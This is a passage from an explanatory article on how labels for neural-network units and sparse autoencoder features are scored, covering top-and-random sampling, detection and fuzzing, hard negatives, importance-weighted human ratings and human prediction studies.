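| Scoring method | Inputs it uses | Error it is likely to miss |
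|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of top examples | The strongest only | Label too broad, or too narrow for weaker activations |
| Simulation with top-and-random sampling | The strongest, plus random ones | The same two errors |
| Detection and fuzzing | Active ones of every strength, plus random inactive ones | Label too broad |
| Generated text | New texts that fit the label | Label too narrow |
| Full-range correlation | All inputs, or a weighted sample | Neither, if the sample is large enough |

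### Scores from the strongest examples

In the simplest method, people look at a unit's top-activating examples and say whether the label fits each one. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most common way to check a label. They point out that it measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations, so raters would give the label "stop" a perfect score.

OpenAI's simulation method usually scores a label on a mixture of top-activating and randomly drawn inputs, called top-and-random sampling, so the sample includes some inactive inputs. Using random inputs alone would require a large, expensive sample. A small one usually contains no active snippets, and the correlation is undefined for a unit whose activation never changes. Including the top examples guarantees some activity.

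But the random half is too small to reveal most broad labels. In the "stop" corpus, the counterexamples are the 9,000 inactive snippets that contain the word, or 0.9% of the total. The chance that 25 random snippets include none of them is

0.991²⁵ ≈ 0.80

The label "stop" makes no mistakes in about 80% of samples with 25 top-activating and 25 random snippets. If we record each snippet only as active or inactive, the label's correlation with the unit in these samples is 1. Another 18% of samples contain one counterexample, which lowers the correlation only to 0.96. Over the whole corpus, the correlation is 0.31.

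Huang and colleagues give a similar example to explain how labels that had scored 0.8 or more could do so badly in their audit. OpenAI had calculated those scores from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reflect the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

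The audit combined precision *P* and recall *R* into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. F1 averaged 0.56 for the 300 labels and had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. The labels with the highest original scores were therefore no more accurate than those that had only just reached 0.8.

The original score is therefore a poor way to choose among labels that all score well. It may still be useful over a wider range, because every label in the audit had scored at least 0.8, and looking at only one end of a range can hide a relationship, as it did in Collier and Mahoney's invented data.

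Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2 XL's output as their labels implied. For a neuron labelled "years", a researcher can run a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" while setting the neuron to the value it had for a different year. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to the year after that one. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects. A single neuron may have too little influence to change an answer, so this result is weaker evidence against the labels than their low precision and recall.

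### Two sanity tests for scores

For the "pet" neuron, recall can't rule out the label "animal" and precision can't rule out "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that any scoring method should pass. Both start from the correct label and a list of the inputs that fit it.

The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random other inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change makes the label worse, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from eight settings, covering both image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. To pass, a method's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least 90% of units in every test.

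The table gives results on real units for some of the 18 methods. The last column shows the score each method would give the label "stop" in the invented corpus, and a perfect label would score 1.

| Method | Falls when half are missing | Falls when the list doubles | Score for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 1 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.991 |
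| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.995 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Usually 1 |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.31 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.18 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.10 |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the label's prediction is correct. It is misleading for rare properties, because a label that fitted no inputs would still be correct on 99.9% of the snippets in the "stop" corpus. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. The empty label scores only 0.5 on this measure, but "stop" still scores 0.995 because its 9,000 false predictions are a tiny share of the 999,000 inactive snippets.

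Most of the failures occur because the units are rarely active. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every method except recall gave a clearly lower score after the list doubled. As the units became rarer, this drop in score shrank towards zero for the methods that fail. Sparse autoencoder features are active on far less than 10% of inputs, so they are among the units on which these methods work worst.

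The extra-labels test adds random inputs to the correct label, which is not how real labels go wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they instead replaced the correct label with a real broader category. They regard the tests as a minimum, since a method can pass them and still be unreliable in other respects.

Another experiment used units whose function is already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for one class. The researchers scored every unit with every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. The measure is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and close to 0 for guessing. Correlation had the highest average, 0.88, but this fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, about the same as the 0.67 for recall.

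Part of that fall may come from the smaller sample, since the top-and-random version used only 50 inputs. But the comparison with recall suggests that the random half of the sample added very little.

### Detection and fuzzing

A scoring method that uses less compute per input can cover more of a unit's range. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the token-by-token predictions of simulation with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model is given a label and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

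Fuzzing and detection can give usefully different scores for the same label. In fuzzing, a mark on "stop" in the passage "they don't stop at night" is correct, and a mark on "night" is incorrect. The label "stop" is enough to tell these marks apart, although it omits the negation. Detection also tests the label on passages that don't activate the feature, where the omission could matter. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using both methods, since a label that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

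They tested each label on 100 active passages, meaning those with an activation above zero, and 100 inactive ones. To choose the active passages, they ranked all of them by activation, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and took ten passages from each. This corrects the bias towards strong activations. For the unit whose 400 strongest passages contain "stop" and whose 600 weakest contain "wait", the label "stop" would fit only 40 of the 100 active passages tested.

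As in the earlier experiment with GPT-2 features, labels written from the strongest examples missed more of the weakly active passages than labels written from examples of every strength. But they also wrongly matched fewer inactive ones, and the labels written from examples of every strength were sometimes too broad. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring only on the strongest passages would have hidden how often the first kind of label missed weakly active ones.

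Choosing the inactive passages at random does not solve the other problem. A random sample of 100 inactive "stop" snippets has about a 40% chance of containing no counterexample, and the label "stop" would average 99.5% accuracy. EleutherAI, where Paulo and colleagues developed the method, acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. In its early experiments with fuzzing, the scoring model almost completely failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on randomly chosen tokens.

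Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model and 100 passages per feature, would cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 if the model had to predict one token at a time. These are 2024 prices, but the ratios depend mainly on how much text each method needs.

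They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels on 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The highest rating was for a label that "describes the activation of the tokens", so the ratings mostly measure how well a label accounts for activity. Agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify labels that are too broad.

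A low score on all these methods may also mean that the label describes a unit's inputs when it should describe the unit's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features, they propose changing the feature's value while the model writes, then measuring whether the resulting text makes the label easier for another model to guess. This method would suit the "John" neuron, whose meaning was clear from its output but not from its inputs.

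### Texts written to fit a label

A positive hypothesis test, in which a model writes texts to fit the label, can show that the label "stop" is too broad. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels, with ten texts for each, and found that for a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature. Some of those labels probably omitted a necessary context, but the model may also have written poor examples.

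Scores calculated from generated inputs are less useful for finding labels that are too narrow. If the label is "dog", the researcher compares generated dog pictures with ordinary pictures. Some of the ordinary pictures may also show dogs, but nobody has marked them, so the list of inputs that fit the label is incomplete, much like the list in the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on generated inputs alone.

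Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire used this kind of test as one of three for their neuron descriptions. A model used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions must contain information about what activates a neuron most strongly. But a description can pass this test without mentioning a neuron's other meanings, and a description that is too broad could also pass if the texts happened to meet the condition it left out.

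### What 95% accuracy against random text means

Goodfire's 95% figure comes from a detection test. If half the passages activated the unit, a judge model that ignored the description would be right 50% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the descriptions are about the right subject.

A score of 95% on such a test is much weaker evidence that labels are precise, since the label "stop" would score 99.5% even though its precision on ordinary text is 10%. How much the remaining 5% matters depends on which passages the judge gets wrong. The table applies the judge's error rates to a million ordinary passages, assuming that one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron strongly enough to count and that half the test passages are active.

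| Where the judge's errors fall | Active passages it finds, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 999,000 | Share of its "active" predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on active passages | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| Equally on both kinds | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Only on random passages | 1,000 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

All three rows have 95% accuracy in the test. The problem is smaller for neurons that are active more often. If one passage in ten counted as active, the middle row would give 68% instead of 1.9%. Reporting the false-alarm rate separately, along with how often the neuron is active, would let readers do this calculation.

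Goodfire's third test is harder to pass with a vague description because the score comes from the network's own performance, and the size of each activation matters as well as its subject. A model used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token, concentrating on strong activations. The researchers then replaced the real values in the network with these predictions. This undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that any replacement could have undone. The result supports the claim that short descriptions capture much of what neurons do when strongly active, but it doesn't cover weaker activations.

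### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are a better test of precision than random text. EleutherAI suggested finding them through a feature's neighbours, which are other features with similar directions **d**. If one feature is active on "don't stop" and a neighbour on "stop here", the neighbour's examples are good counterexamples to labelling the first feature "stop".

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives a full design for such a test. The paper is mainly about how a few enormous activation values distort the evaluation of autoencoders, but Delisle and Tan also needed to score labels fairly. They first split a set of Wikipedia articles into two parts of about 500,000 tokens each, one for writing labels and one for testing them.

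A model wrote each label after reading up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations. Another model tested the label on up to 50 active examples from across those quarters and 50 random inactive ones. A second test replaced the random examples with up to 50 on which the feature was inactive but a similar feature was active. The two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Mistral, took turns writing and testing the labels.

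Delisle and Tan measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the testing model gives a randomly chosen active example a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, where guessing gives 0.5. They ran the test on 100 randomly chosen features from an autoencoder for each of eight language models.

| Model that wrote the labels | Random inactive examples | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
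| Mistral | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.71 |

The average score for Qwen's labels fell from 0.79 to 0.68, which removes about 40% of their advantage over guessing. Much of these labels' apparent quality therefore came from how easy it is to tell a feature's examples from unrelated text.

Hard negatives can also affect which method looks better. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary autoencoders with ones trained after removing the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations. For the 100 most important features in GPT-2, with Mistral writing the labels, the new method raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.72 against random examples, but against hard negatives AUROC went from 0.63 to 0.62. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a gain from 0.59 to 0.70 against random examples also disappeared against hard negatives. The gain survived on several other models.

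Hard negatives deliberately include far more near misses than ordinary text does, so a score on them doesn't estimate a label's precision in ordinary text. If half of the hard negatives for the "don't stop" unit contained "stop", the label "stop" would get an accuracy of 75%, compared with 99.5% on random examples and a precision of 10% in ordinary text. Neighbours also supply only the near misses for which the autoencoder has a feature, so a label can pass the test and still be too broad in some other way.

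When a label names particular words, a program can avoid this problem by testing a random sample of the snippets that contain them.

### Weighted samples and unreliable raters

Correlation over the whole range of activations passes both sanity tests, but someone must judge whether the label fits each input. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that judging 50,000 images for one neuron and one label costs about $600. Doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost nearly a million dollars.

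A smaller random sample is cheaper, but most concepts are so rare that it will probably include no image that fits the label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that it is then impossible to estimate the correlation accurately.

Importance sampling solves this by drawing some inputs more often than others and then weighting them to correct for it. In the "stop" corpus, we could draw 100 snippets from the 10,000 that contain the word and 100 from the 990,000 that don't. About ten of the first hundred would be active. Each of those hundred stands for 100 snippets in the corpus, so we would estimate 1,000 active and 9,000 inactive snippets with "stop". Each of the second hundred stands for 9,900. With these weights, 200 snippets are enough to give a correlation close to the true value of 0.31.

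Top-and-random sampling also favours some inputs, but the usual score weights all the sampled inputs equally. The label "stop" looks perfect because the score doesn't correct for the sampling.

The best inputs to draw are those that contribute most to the correlation. If *a* is a unit's activation on an image and *c* is whether the label fits, both measured from their averages in units of standard deviation, the correlation is the average of *a* × *c* over all images. The ideal chance of drawing an image is therefore proportional to the size of that product:

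q(x) ∝ |a(x) × c(x)|

Calculating the activation takes little compute, but *c* is unknown until raters have looked at the images. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates it with SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Because SigLIP can be wrong, the method spreads a fifth of the sampling probability evenly over all images, so every image has some chance of selection. Each sampled image is then weighted in proportion to p(x)/q(x), where *p* is its probability under uniform sampling and *q* is the probability actually used. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

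Raters also make mistakes, at a rate of about 23% on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. At that rate, most of the images marked as fitting a rare concept won't fit it. If 500 of 50,000 images fit a label, a rater will correctly mark 385 of them and wrongly mark 11,385 others.

Taking the majority vote of three people helps but doesn't account for how rare the concept is, so the researchers use Bayes' theorem instead. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that an image fits the label by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. If 5% of images fit, three "yes" votes raise the probability from 5% to 66%. Two "yes" votes and one "no" raise it only to 15%, although a majority vote would count that image as a fit. The researchers can also replace the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed by a factor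 of about three.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that the two methods together cut the cost of their study about 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, which made 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels. Three people rated each of 180 images per pair.

Oikarinen and Weng's linear method, restricted here to one concept per neuron, produced the best labels, but their correlation with the neurons' activations was only about 0.2, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Newer methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest activations, which led to labels that were too specific.

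The ranking warrants caution for two reasons. The winning method came from the same research group as the study, and it was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, which this score rewards. It also used SigLIP to write its labels, while the study used SigLIP to choose images and interpret ratings. In the 2025 version, the linear method still came first when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, which partly eases the second concern. Neither concern explains why every method scored so low.

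### Testing people instead of labels

Another approach is to test, without using labels, whether examples help people predict what a unit will do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested with 323 people recruited online whether synthetic images that maximise the activation of a unit in InceptionV1 explain the unit better than photographs do. Supporters of synthetic images argue that photographs can mislead. For example, a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so photographs may not show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face.

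On each trial, participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a new photograph that strongly activates the unit. A square covered part of each copy, placed where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
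| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs with the strongest activations | 67% |
| None | 60% |

People did better than chance even without reference images, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Both kinds of reference image raised accuracy by seven or eight percentage points, and the synthetic ones had no real advantage.

Top-activating examples did help in this experiment, but the gain was small even though every test photograph came from the top of the unit's range, where such examples should be most informative. The experiment provides no evidence about weakly active or inactive images.

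In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a larger study, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people a unit's most and least activating images and asked them to predict whether a new image would strongly activate the unit. Units in larger networks were no easier to predict.

A lack of practice or motivation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in the 2021 task. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and were right 73% of the time with photographs, 69% with synthetic images and 62% with no reference images.
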